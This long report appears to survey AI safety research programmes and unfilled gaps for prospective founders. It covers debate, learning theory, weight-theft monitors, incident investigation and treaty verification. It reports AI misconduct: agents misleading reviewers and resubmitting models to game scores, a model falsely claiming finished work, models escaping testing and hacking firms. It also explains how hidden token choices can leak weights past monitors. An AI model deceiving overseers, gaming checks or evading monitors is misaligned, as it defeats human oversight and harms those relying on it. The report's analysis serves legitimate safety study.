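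"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computing power. An honest prover can win too, but only with a stable argument, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change its conclusion. Suppose a conclusion requires 1,024 independent claims to be true. If each claim is 99.99 per cent likely, the conclusion is 90 per cent likely, but if each is 99.9 per cent likely, the conclusion is only 36 per cent likely. Few human judges could tell a 99.99 per cent claim from a 99.9 per cent one, so this argument is unstable and the prover would lose even if it were right. A program that passes many overlapping tests makes a more stable case, because a mistake about one test hardly matters.

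The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because it defined stability badly. Three co-authors found the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. The corrected theorem describes the debaters' best available strategies, but training may not produce models that use them. The judge also has to be right about the final claim. Irving, who co-wrote the paper, still says there is no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He adds that today's models can't keep up a debate for more than a few turns, so experiments on them can't reveal much about how a superintelligence would argue.

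### Singular learning theory

Even a perfect judge can reward only a model's behaviour, so a model that has learned to be honest can earn the same rewards as one that has learned to be honest only when somebody might check. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, may help explain which of several solutions a network will learn when all of them perform equally well in training.

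A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss measures how badly it does on the training data. Around a good setting of the parameters there are others that are nearly as good. If we tolerate less extra loss, fewer settings qualify. The learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly their volume shrinks:

volume of low-loss settings ≈ constant × tolerance^λ

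If a network has a single parameter, w, and its loss is w², a tolerance of 0.0001 allows any w between −0.01 and 0.01. If its loss is w⁴, the same tolerance allows any w between −0.1 and 0.1. Cutting the tolerance from 1 to 0.0001 therefore shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only 10, so λ is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) applies this measure to the neighbourhood of one particular solution. A low coefficient means that a great many settings do almost the same job, and in that sense the solution is simple. The theory says that learning trades simplicity against accuracy, as a formula in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows. Leaving out a small term, it is:

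free energy ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples, and the solution with the lowest free energy is favoured. Suppose solution A is simpler but slightly less accurate than solution B. A has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while B has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50.

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 179 | 445 | A |
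| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,576 | B |

B becomes more likely than A at about 43,000 examples. Over about 1,000 examples, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of A to 100 to 1 in favour of B, because they depend exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two solutions. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calls such changes phase transitions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to models that learn from rewards, and predicts that they move in stages from simple, poor strategies to complex, better ones.

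If developers could predict these stages, they could choose their training data most carefully just before a model settled on a new way of solving its tasks. Resolution says the theory might show when to intervene, but not what behaviour to aim for. If an honest and a dishonest solution have the same loss, the theory predicts that training will favour the one with the lower coefficient, which might be the dishonest one.

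The theory is far from being able to make such predictions about a frontier model. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that it is exact only for Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible settings at once. Developers use gradient descent, which starts from one setting and improves it in small steps. Most of the evidence also comes from small networks. Mathematicians have calculated the coefficient for a few simple types of network, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper limits for three-layer networks. Researchers have to estimate it for larger networks, which can take many passes through the data.

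Irving suggests an experiment that a much smaller organisation could probably afford. Researchers would save perhaps 1,000 versions of a small model during training, then change the training at different points to see where it can branch towards good or bad behaviour. They could then check whether the theory, or a simpler measurement, predicted the branches.

### Heuristic arguments

A training method that usually works could still leave a rare failure. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one task out of a billion. If customers gave it a billion tasks a day, it would cause about one catastrophe a day. A million random tests would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure. By the rule that gave 1 per cent for 300 clean runs, the tester would need three billion clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than one in a billion. That would cost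 $30 million at one cent a run, and $30 billion at $10 a run, a more likely price if each task takes an agent hours.

A heuristic argument estimates the failure rate from how the model works, without waiting for a failure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing a formal version of such arguments, which draws on mathematical proof and the study of models' inner workings, according to *What is everyone working on in AI alignment?*

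Suppose a model tries to escape from its developer only if it notices an opportunity, believes nobody is watching, and ignores a rule against escaping. If each of these happens in one task out of 1,000, testers will see each about 100 times in 100,000 tests. If the three events are independent, they coincide in one task out of a billion, so the testers can estimate a rate that is too low to measure directly.

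But suppose somebody studies the model's inner workings and finds that it ignores the rule half the time when it detects an opportunity and predicts that nobody is watching. The estimate then rises 500-fold, to one in two million. Heuristic arguments differ from proofs in that new information can overturn them. Mathematicians reason similarly when they predict that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two. Nobody has proved this, but it follows if primes are scattered roughly at random.

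A tester who doesn't know that the three conditions are connected may wrongly assume that they aren't. A capable model could easily connect them, since it has most reason to ignore the rule when it can get away with it. So the method depends on understanding large models much better than anyone does now. Until then, it could still be useful for finding failures that happen, say, once in ten million tasks, where testers can run some direct tests to check the estimates.

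### Asymptotic guarantees

A proof about the training method would be the strongest reason for confidence. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if some quantity, such as training time or the amount of data, is large enough.

The proof may not give the size of a constant in its bound. Suppose it shows that the risk is at most C ÷ √n after n training examples, where C is a fixed number. If C is 1, then 10,000 examples are enough to guarantee a risk of at most 1 per cent. If C is 1,000, it takes ten billion. The bound is true in both cases, but only the first is much use to a developer with a million examples.

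According to Resolution, such guarantees exist for some algorithms that learn from rewards, but not for neural networks. Proofs about simpler learners usually assume that the learner tries every action in every situation many times, or that it finds the best possible solution. A large network never meets most of the situations it could face. Nobody has proved which of a large network's many low-loss solutions gradient descent will find, or how that solution will behave on tasks unlike the training data.

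Resolution plans to assume that training works in a certain way, prove that a method such as debate would then be safe, and use experiments to bring real training closer to the assumption. The theorem about provers and estimators has this form. Resolution isn't trying to prove a guarantee for neural networks, so a developer would also need to know how far training could depart from the assumption before the conclusion failed. For example, a proof that requires a perfect judge doesn't cover a judge who is right 99 per cent of the time, unless somebody proves a version that allows for errors.

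### Whether AI can do the research

Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years, although he accepts it could take ten. Eighty people are unlikely to finish all this work in three years, so Resolution is counting on AI models to speed it up.

Its case for automation rests on two recent changes. Since late 2025, coding agents have become good enough to run experiments, and frontier models have begun to produce original mathematics, including a disproof of one of Paul Erdős's conjectures. Irving argues that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. Researchers can also test a theory's predictions, so a false idea has to pass both a proof check and an experiment.

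A valid proof can still prove the wrong thing, for example if its definition of honesty allows some kinds of deception. Resolution admits that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models are worse at this than the best human researchers. It isn't confident that automation will work in time.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains how automating alignment research could go wrong even if the models aren't trying to sabotage it. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is safe. The danger is that an assessment could be convincing but contain a mistake that nobody notices. Irving co-wrote the paper, so he is warning about a strategy that his own organisation depends on.

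Some tasks are crisp, such as proving a theorem, while others are fuzzy, meaning that experts disagree about what a good answer is. Deciding whether an honesty test really measures honesty is a fuzzy task. If people often misjudge such work and reward models for satisfying them, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those people can't see. Models may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

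Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies all suggest that it isn't. If each study would wrongly clear a scheming model half the time, and their errors are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that this theory is wrong in a way that makes every study clear the model. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5 per cent, roughly a hundred times higher, even though nobody made a mistake in any individual study. Studies run by copies of one model are especially likely to share such an assumption.

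Human researchers also share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation makes this problem worse, but they don't measure by how much. Their most direct evidence is that current models misreport difficult work. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, the model falsely claimed in 29 per cent of attempts that it had finished. People can catch that kind of false claim fairly easily, so the result doesn't show how often they would miss a subtler error.

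*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026, is the most thorough test so far of how well automation works on easier tasks. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small model. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the results. They couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

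For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for a further trial still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But many of the problems remained. In two of the runs on flattery, the agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect score.

The comparison with people favoured the agents. The 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But people had up to eight hours to propose an idea and no chance to improve it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Luck alone would raise such a score. If random error typically moved a result by two points, the best of 150 equally good methods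 would look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

A second experiment comes closer to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The agent used only about 2,400 training examples. However, it was working to raise the model's score on this same kind of audit, so 65 per cent may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

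The agents also cheated. The monitors flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of these methods became a reported result. But the final reviewer was another copy of Opus 4.8, which might miss the same things as the agents, so the true rate could be higher.

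Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because tests already existed for them, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating work that is harder to judge. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can improve a model's score on a known test, but it doesn't show whether AI can identify which tests matter for a superintelligence. Resolution's work on theory is only partly easy to judge, because a computer can check the proofs but not the definitions.

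### Programmes without a well-funded home

Resolution's grant has changed which programmes most need a new organisation.

| Programme | Main home | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and other scalable oversight | Resolution, Google DeepMind | Large |
| Singular learning theory | Resolution | Large |
| Models' personas | Resolution; developers' own experiments | Large, but the theory has hardly begun |
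| Heuristic arguments | ARC | Smaller, though ARC is growing |
| Game theory for AI agents | Scattered researchers | No home on Resolution's scale |
| Independent checks of automated alignment research | AISI has proposed experiments | No home on Resolution's scale |

Resolution listed heuristic arguments and game theory at launch, but Irving left them out when he later named its initial areas. He included agent foundations, which overlaps with game theory, and Resolution is open to new proposals. A founder should ask which areas now have a director before assuming that Resolution isn't covering heuristic arguments or game theory.

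Game theory would suit a small group of mathematicians. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. A theorem in logic shows that two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, and no program can exploit them. AI agents that can inspect one another might therefore be able to make agreements that people can't, including agreements against the people they work for. Nobody knows how long the proofs would have to be in practice, which Levine lists as an open problem for mathematicians new to AI safety.

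Checks of automated research look like the more urgent gap, since Anthropic and Resolution are already automating research. Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments that wouldn't need a frontier developer's resources. In one, a team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. In another, non-experts use AI to judge work that experts can easily mark, which shows how often a convincing answer fools the non-experts. Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of the paper's four authors, have since helped found Resolution. They may well run these experiments there, but Resolution also has to persuade funders that automation works, so somebody without that interest should run them too.

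## Other gaps: security, incidents, agents in use, treaties and model specifications

Five other gaps on the longlist concern protection against model theft, AI incidents, misbehaviour by agents already in use, the verification of treaties, and the documents that state how a model should behave. Theft matters even if a developer aligns its model perfectly, because a thief could train the good behaviour out of it. In all five gaps, a developer or a government controls something that a new organisation would need, such as servers, records or the power to demand answers. How much the organisation could achieve without it varies a good deal between gaps.

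### Protecting model weights

A thief would want a model's weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a call for founders from an incubator named Navigators, lists possible thieves such as terrorists planning a biological attack, a government that would use the model for war and surveillance, and a rival that would have it build a more capable successor without adequate controls. An AI system might also copy its own weights to an outside computer.

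RAND, an American research institute, grades a developer's security by the attackers it should stop. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise the five levels:

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff |
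| 4 | The world's best hacking organisations, in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The same organisations, in most of their top-priority operations |

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the claim. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes both companies as below level 3. At either level, neither company would be likely to stop a determined state. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that in April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release. The group used the model, which is much less serious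 than copying its weights, but it got in without a state's resources.

A new organisation could spend its first year building either of two products that Muehlhauser suggested. One is software that would let a developer do nearly all its work on a model inside confidential computing. The other is router software that detects model weights leaving the company and blocks them.

Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and as it moves between computers, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, so whoever runs the machine can read it. Confidential computing prevents this by having the chip work on the data inside a protected area and sign a statement of which software is running there. The data owner's system releases the decryption key only if that software is on an approved list. Anthropic has described using this approach to protect its model weights and its customers'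 data.

Large companies already build such systems. NVIDIA has published a design that would let a developer install its model on a customer's own machines while keeping control of the weights. Apple, Google and Meta run private AI services on similar principles, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. But Jang reported in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support such systems. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, so a weakness in any of them could expose its weights.

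Confidential computing also doesn't stop a leak through the model's answers if an attacker has taken over the software that generates them. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the server uses a random number to pick one. The attacker can pick the token instead, choosing "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and the customer wouldn't notice.

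Rinberg and colleagues detect this by replaying answers on a second, trusted server with the same random numbers. An honest server should have picked the same tokens nearly every time, with some mismatches because computers round numbers differently, which can reverse a near-tie between two tokens. On one model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the amount an attacker could send unnoticed to less than 0.5 per cent. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

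A patient attacker can hide among the near-ties, so Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up the evidence over many answers. Their monitor works like a gambler betting that an attacker is at work. The stake starts at 1, grows after a suspicious answer and shrinks after a normal one, and the monitor raises the alarm if the stake reaches 200. If there is no attacker, the bets are fair at best, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. With an allowance for errors in setting the odds, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee fails if customers start making different kinds of requests or the company changes its software, unless someone recalibrates the monitor.

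In tests on four models, an attacker who didn't know the random numbers typically set off the alarm within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew them did much better. On one model the monitor raised no alarm in 250 answers, even when the attacker sent 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers like those in the test. Sending a terabyte takes about 260 trillion tokens, which is nearly nine months' output at a trillion tokens a day. The method can greatly slow the theft of a whole model, but it may miss the theft of a key that gives the attacker easier access.

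Several groups are trying to raise the general standard of security. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a company could introduce within 6 to 12 months. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with about 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies. The project aims to make American developers able to switch to level 5 within three to six months of choosing to. Intelligence Security Lab is working on highly secure computer clusters. Coefficient Giving publishes one total for technical safety, security and field-building, so outsiders can't tell how much of its money goes to security.

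RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies could build facilities at level 5, the top level, today with proven technology, including devices that let data flow in only one direction. But these facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors. Those limits might suit an intelligence agency, but they would hardly suit a company that updates a public chatbot every few weeks.

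The largest remaining need is for defences that work at a developer's normal speed. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, says that defences against states remain underfunded and that chip hardening, hardware supply chain security and the prevention of weight theft are neglected. The leak detectors have been tested only on open models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, so the obvious next step is to try them on a frontier developer's live traffic.

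Developers have a strong financial reason to pay for this work themselves, since they would lose a lot of money if someone stole their weights, and both detection papers had a co-author at Anthropic. But they may spend too little, because a theft could cost everyone else much more than it costs the developer. Suppose a theft would cost the company $20 billion and the public $200 billion, and a defence costing $500 million a year would cut the annual chance of theft by one percentage point. On average, the defence would save the company $200 million a year and the public $2 billion a year, so the company would decline to buy it despite the public benefit. A new organisation would be most useful if it made such defences cheap enough for the company to buy.

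### Investigating incidents

A company that doesn't find out why a rival's system failed may repeat the failure. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how models at both companies got out of internal testing and hacked other companies in the summer of 2026. Suppose five other developers run tests with the same flaw, and each would have a similar accident about once every two years. If they learn the cause after six months instead of two weeks, they would have roughly one extra accident between them.

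In American aviation, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), works out the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent another. It doesn't write the safety rules, so it can criticise the regulator as freely as the airline. In a budget request, the NTSB said it was leading or supporting more than 1,000 domestic investigations and more than 200 foreign ones.

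An AI version could agree terms of access with developers before anything went wrong, so that its team could start investigating within days of an incident. It might complete three or four investigations in the first year and publish the cause of each. It could also collect confidential reports of near misses, such as an agent that found a way out of a test but didn't use it. Near misses are more common than disasters and do no damage, and the people involved may talk more freely to a body that can't punish them. NASA has run a reporting system like this for American aviation since the 1970s.

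Existing records of AI incidents are thinner. The Responsible AI Collaborative and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keep databases of incidents such as arrests of people whom face recognition had wrongly identified. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) considers these databases better suited to public accountability than to government use, because their scope and reliability are limited. The organisations that keep them don't send anyone to read a company's logs. METR and Redwood did read the logs after the Hugging Face attack, but Arnold and Llerena, two advocates of a federal investigator quoted by Common Dreams, point out that this inquiry took place "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

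In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* says the board could subpoena evidence, would have to publish its findings, and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Around the same time, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. An American board might find it hard to investigate an incident like that alone.

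Even if the bill passed, it would fill only part of the gap. The board would investigate cyber incidents, particularly those that affect critical infrastructure, so it probably wouldn't investigate a model that gave someone useful help with a biological weapon or quietly sabotaged its own developer's research. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January.

The need for subpoenas is also the main reason to doubt that a private organisation should do this work, since only a government can force a company to hand over its records. A private investigator might also spend two years building a team and then be replaced by a federal board. But legal powers have limits too, and the NTSB cannot force the aviation regulator to adopt its recommendations. It issued 50 recommendations after a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. AVweb's *NTSB*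 reports that the board has called the regulator's responses to 11 of 33 of them unacceptable. One disputed proposal would require a cockpit display of nearby aircraft, which in simulations could have warned the airline's pilots 59 seconds before impact.

A private body seems most likely to succeed at investigating near misses and incidents that the bill does not cover. If Congress did create the board, it would need experienced AI investigators, and a private team would be an obvious place to recruit them.

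### Finding misbehaviour by agents in use

Tests before release don't cover everything customers will ask for, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Records of ordinary use largely avoid both problems. They could reveal misbehaviour while the damage is still small, such as an agent hiding a failed task, deleting files it was supposed to keep or looking for passwords it wasn't given.

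A new organisation could persuade perhaps 20 businesses to share records of their agents' work. It could set traps, such as a fake password file that an agent has no legitimate reason to open, and interview people who use agents all day. By the end of the year it should have published some confirmed cases in enough detail for others to look for similar cases.

Most of the difficulty is in separating real cases from false alarms. Suppose an agent seriously misbehaves in one session out of 100,000, and a detector catches 90 per cent of bad sessions while wrongly flagging one good session in 1,000. In a million sessions, it would flag nine of the ten bad ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take one person more than four working weeks. A second detector that cleared 95 per cent of the false alarms and lost only one of the real cases would cut this to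 about ten hours. The organisation's most valuable product might therefore be a good second detector, which other people could use on records they are unwilling to share.

Developers do much of the monitoring now because they hold the records. Among outside groups, Transluce studies incidents, and Redwood, which has a large new grant, works on detection. But outsiders rarely see what agents do for customers. Even METR's team embedded at Anthropic can't see customer data.

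Customers may not know what AI they use either. According to ExecutiveGov, auditors found that 73 of the US Department of Agriculture's 82 known uses of AI lacked authorisation to operate and didn't appear in its cybersecurity tracking system. An organisation that asked such a customer for its agents' records would first have to help it identify which agents it uses.

The best argument for leaving this to developers is that they see far more sessions. If 20 businesses each supplied 50,000 sessions, the organisation would have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one session out of ten million. A developer with a billion sessions a day would see about 100 examples each day. The organisation's smaller sample is still useful for detecting more common faults, because developers have an interest in finding none.

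Better security could make this gap harder to fill. Private AI services hide conversations from the company that hosts them, which is good for customers but leaves fewer people able to notice an agent misbehaving. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users must still trust the systems that monitor for abuse. A team with experience of both privacy and monitoring could usefully design detectors that run inside the protected area and report only suspected cases, so that no person reads the rest.

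### Verifying international agreements

Two governments might both prefer to limit very large training runs, yet refuse to sign a treaty because each expects the other to cheat. Verification makes an agreement possible by making cheating unattractive, and inspectors don't have to be certain of catching it to do that. If a secret training run is worth 10 units to a country, and getting caught would mean losing 50, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 20 per cent.

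The most concrete method is to check how each country uses its AI chips. It might work like this:

1. Each country declares its large data centres and the serial numbers of the chips inside.
2. At random times, each chip calculates a fingerprint of the model in its memory and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. A fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the model, but doesn't reveal what the model contains.
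3. The country states what each group of chips was doing, for example running a named model for customers.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random and compare the fingerprints with the declaration.
5. If the chips were training a model, inspectors repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the training on computers that both countries trust, and check that they get the same result.

Random selection reduces the number of chips that inspectors need to check. If a country secretly diverts 1 per cent of its chips, a random inspection of 300 chips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one diverted chip, whether the country owns 100,000 chips or ten million. If it diverts only 0.1 per cent, the chance is 26 per cent, which would still deter cheating in the example.

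Inspectors could also use the replay method that Rinberg and colleagues developed against theft. Replaying a sample of answers would confirm that they came from the declared model, and the total number of answers would show how much work the chips had done. If that work accounted for only 60 per cent of the chips' capacity, the country would have to explain the remaining 40 per cent.

The method depends on a chip that reports accurately even when its owner wants to falsify the reports. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, by the research non-profit MIRI, examines the leading candidate, a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is the protected area that confidential computing uses. It also considers chips with a single model permanently built into the metal. These are possible in theory, but they could do almost nothing except run that model, and developers change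 their models too often to want them. A TEE would let a country run new software, as long as the country couldn't run forbidden software undetected.

A TEE is much easier to trust in a friendly company's data centre than in a rival state's. A government that owns the chips can open them in a laboratory, and if it extracts a single key, it can sign false reports. China might also suspect that an American chip contained a backdoor. Checking declared chips won't reveal undeclared data centres. To find those, inspectors would need other evidence, such as sales records, electricity use or satellite images.

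A new group could spend its first year running a contest in which one team hides a forbidden training run on 64 ordinary chips and another tries to find it. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, renting the chips for the year would cost about $1.7 million, which is within the usual range of Astralis Foundation's grants. A founder should check which projects Astralis chose in its autumn round before starting a similar one.

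This is the most speculative of the five gaps, because the work would be wasted if no government ever wanted a treaty, and governments that did might trust only their own inspectors. But a treaty might become urgent after a serious accident, when there would be little time to invent a way of checking compliance. Chipmakers are improving TEEs for commercial reasons, so a small group could leave the hardware to them and concentrate on attacks by a chip's owner, which commercial customers worry about much less.

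### Writing better model specifications

A model specification states how a developer wants its model to behave, including what it should refuse and whose instructions come first when they conflict. If the specification gives no guidance, or contradictory guidance, on one task in 10,000, a model that handles a million tasks a day will make 100 decisions a day that nobody has thought about. Specifications also affect who holds power. A very capable model that put one executive's orders above the law could help that person do serious harm while behaving as its developer intended.

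Assessors need specifications too. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's system to finish its task. If its specification requires it to stop and report when the permitted method fails, it has clearly misbehaved. If the specification only requires it to be helpful and persistent, the developer can dispute whether the model or the specification is at fault.

The team might start its first year with the documents developers have published. It would write several hundred difficult cases, ask readers what the documents require in each case, and then see what the model does. If readers disagree with one another, the document is unclear. If they agree but the model does something else, the training has failed. If the model does what the document requires and nearly everyone thinks the result is bad, the rule is wrong.

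Writing cases for conflicts between rules would take the most work. A document with 40 rules has 780 pairs that might conflict, so ten cases for each pair would make 7,800. People could write the first few hundred and use a model to draft the rest, but they would have to check the drafts carefully, because a model trained on a specification may have the same gaps as the specification.

Developers' own staff write these documents, sometimes almost alone, as at Anthropic. Muehlhauser wanted outside projects to develop better specifications and campaign for them, but he gave no examples of groups already doing so. Some may exist by now, since his list is a year old and a few people could start such a project without attracting much attention. A founder should therefore ask the staff who write each developer's specification which outsiders they hear from. Having outsiders review changes before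 they take effect would be especially useful. These reviewers could also ask whether the published document covers models that only the company's staff use, and how it applies to large groups of agents.

Only the developer can adopt a better specification. It might welcome free advice on unclear wording but ignore objections to a rule that makes money. It might also prefer to keep the specification vague, since a precise one makes failures easier to prove. Researchers also still have no reliable way to make a model follow its specification. A team of four or five could probably do most of the useful work, so it may not need its own office, board and fundraiser, but it would need enough independence to publish a finding that a developer disliked.

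### Crisis channels

Muehlhauser's list also includes ways for companies and countries to calm a crisis. His example is Catalink, a project to give leaders of nuclear-armed states a line that still works when ordinary communications fail. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, runs the project. AI could create a similar need. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous system had attacked it, but OpenAI didn't reveal until days later that its models were responsible. If those agents had hit another country's power grid, its government might have spent those days wondering whether the United States had attacked it.

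The technology for such a channel is fairly simple. It is harder to get companies and governments to decide in advance who will answer, what they can disclose and how the other side will know a message is genuine. An organisation that already has governments' trust could probably add AI to its work sooner than a newcomer could earn that trust. A newcomer might do better with a channel between developers, which could start with two companies and a list of after-hours contacts.

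## Whether to found a new organisation or enlarge an existing one

Filling a gap doesn't always require a new organisation. An existing team could grow, a developer could set up its own team, or a government could create a unit. Many of the arguments for new organisations come from people who have just founded one or want to fund one, so it helps to compare them with what has happened since.

### Four remedies

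| Remedy | Speed | Access | Independence | Pay | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New independent body | Often a year or more before useful work | Negotiates from nothing | Potentially the highest | Whatever donors will support | Has to build its own |
| Growth of an existing body | Months, until its managers run out of time | Can extend agreements it already has | Keeps its present ties | Whatever donors will support | Has systems, but more people to protect |
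| Team inside a developer | Fast | The best | The weakest | The highest, often with shares | The developer's own |
| Government unit | Slow to set up | Voluntary, unless the law changes | Free of the companies, but not of ministers | Usually the lowest | Can handle state secrets |

A team inside a developer starts with models, records and computing power that outsiders struggle to get, but the developer can close it at any time, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team. Staff may also find it hard to speak in public. Mowshowitz says in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that company culture discourages current employees from discussing the risks of AI, and that some lack permission, especially at Anthropic. In November, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours (2026) complained of "fresh clauses gagging staff" at the leading companies. Both men are outspoken critics of those companies. Even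 so, an in-house team is a better choice for work the developer wants done anyway, such as detecting stolen weights, than for checking the developer's own claims.

A government unit could have legal powers that no private body has, though the British and American institutes still test models only with developers' consent. Their main difficulty is keeping staff, a problem Alexander Berger mentions in Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). He was explaining why philanthropy should do this work, but recent departures from AISI support his point. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and at least two members of its alignment team left to found Resolution. Berger also expects regulators to hire from philanthropic groups later, so money spent on a private team may eventually strengthen a public one.

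### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn had recently started Apollo Research when he wrote *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), and he warned readers that he was biased. He thought that people should normally join an existing organisation and help it grow, but that the circumstances were unusual because so many able people wanted to work on AI safety and couldn't find jobs.

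He judged that the applicants in Apollo's first hiring round could have staffed a handful of new organisations. He guessed, without a solid method, that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as places for them. The lower figure covers people who could contribute within about a month, and the higher one includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring.

One reader, who seemed to be exactly the sort of person he meant, had led a data science team and then spent a year and a half researching alignment alone while one organisation after another rejected him. The reader later added that the post had led him to a good position. Better introductions to employers might therefore fix part of the problem without new organisations.

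Hobbhahn's other main argument was that existing organisations would grow the field too slowly. He compared alignment to the Manhattan Project, which involved 130,000 people, and the Moon landings, which involved 400,000. The alignment field then had perhaps 100 to 500 people. He wanted it to grow tenfold every two years, but thought existing organisations could manage tenfold growth only about every four years.

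At his preferred rate, the field would have had between 3,200 and 16,000 people by autumn 2026. The real number is probably between 1,400 and 2,100, even including policy staff. He was right that existing organisations wouldn't grow fast enough to meet his target, but we can't tell from this whether the additional people would have done useful work.

He also thought that failure would do little harm, since most employees of a failed organisation would otherwise not have worked on AI safety at all. That depends on where the staff come from. In an invented example, three experienced researchers who each do one unit of useful work a year leave to found an organisation. They spend half their time on hiring and fundraising, so the field loses 1.5 units a year. They hire ten newcomers, who contribute nothing in the first year and 0.4 units each in the second. In total, the field is 1.5 units worse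 off after one year but one unit better off after two. If eight of the ten had left equally useful jobs in AI safety, the other two would never make up for the founders' lost time.

Hobbhahn answers five objections:

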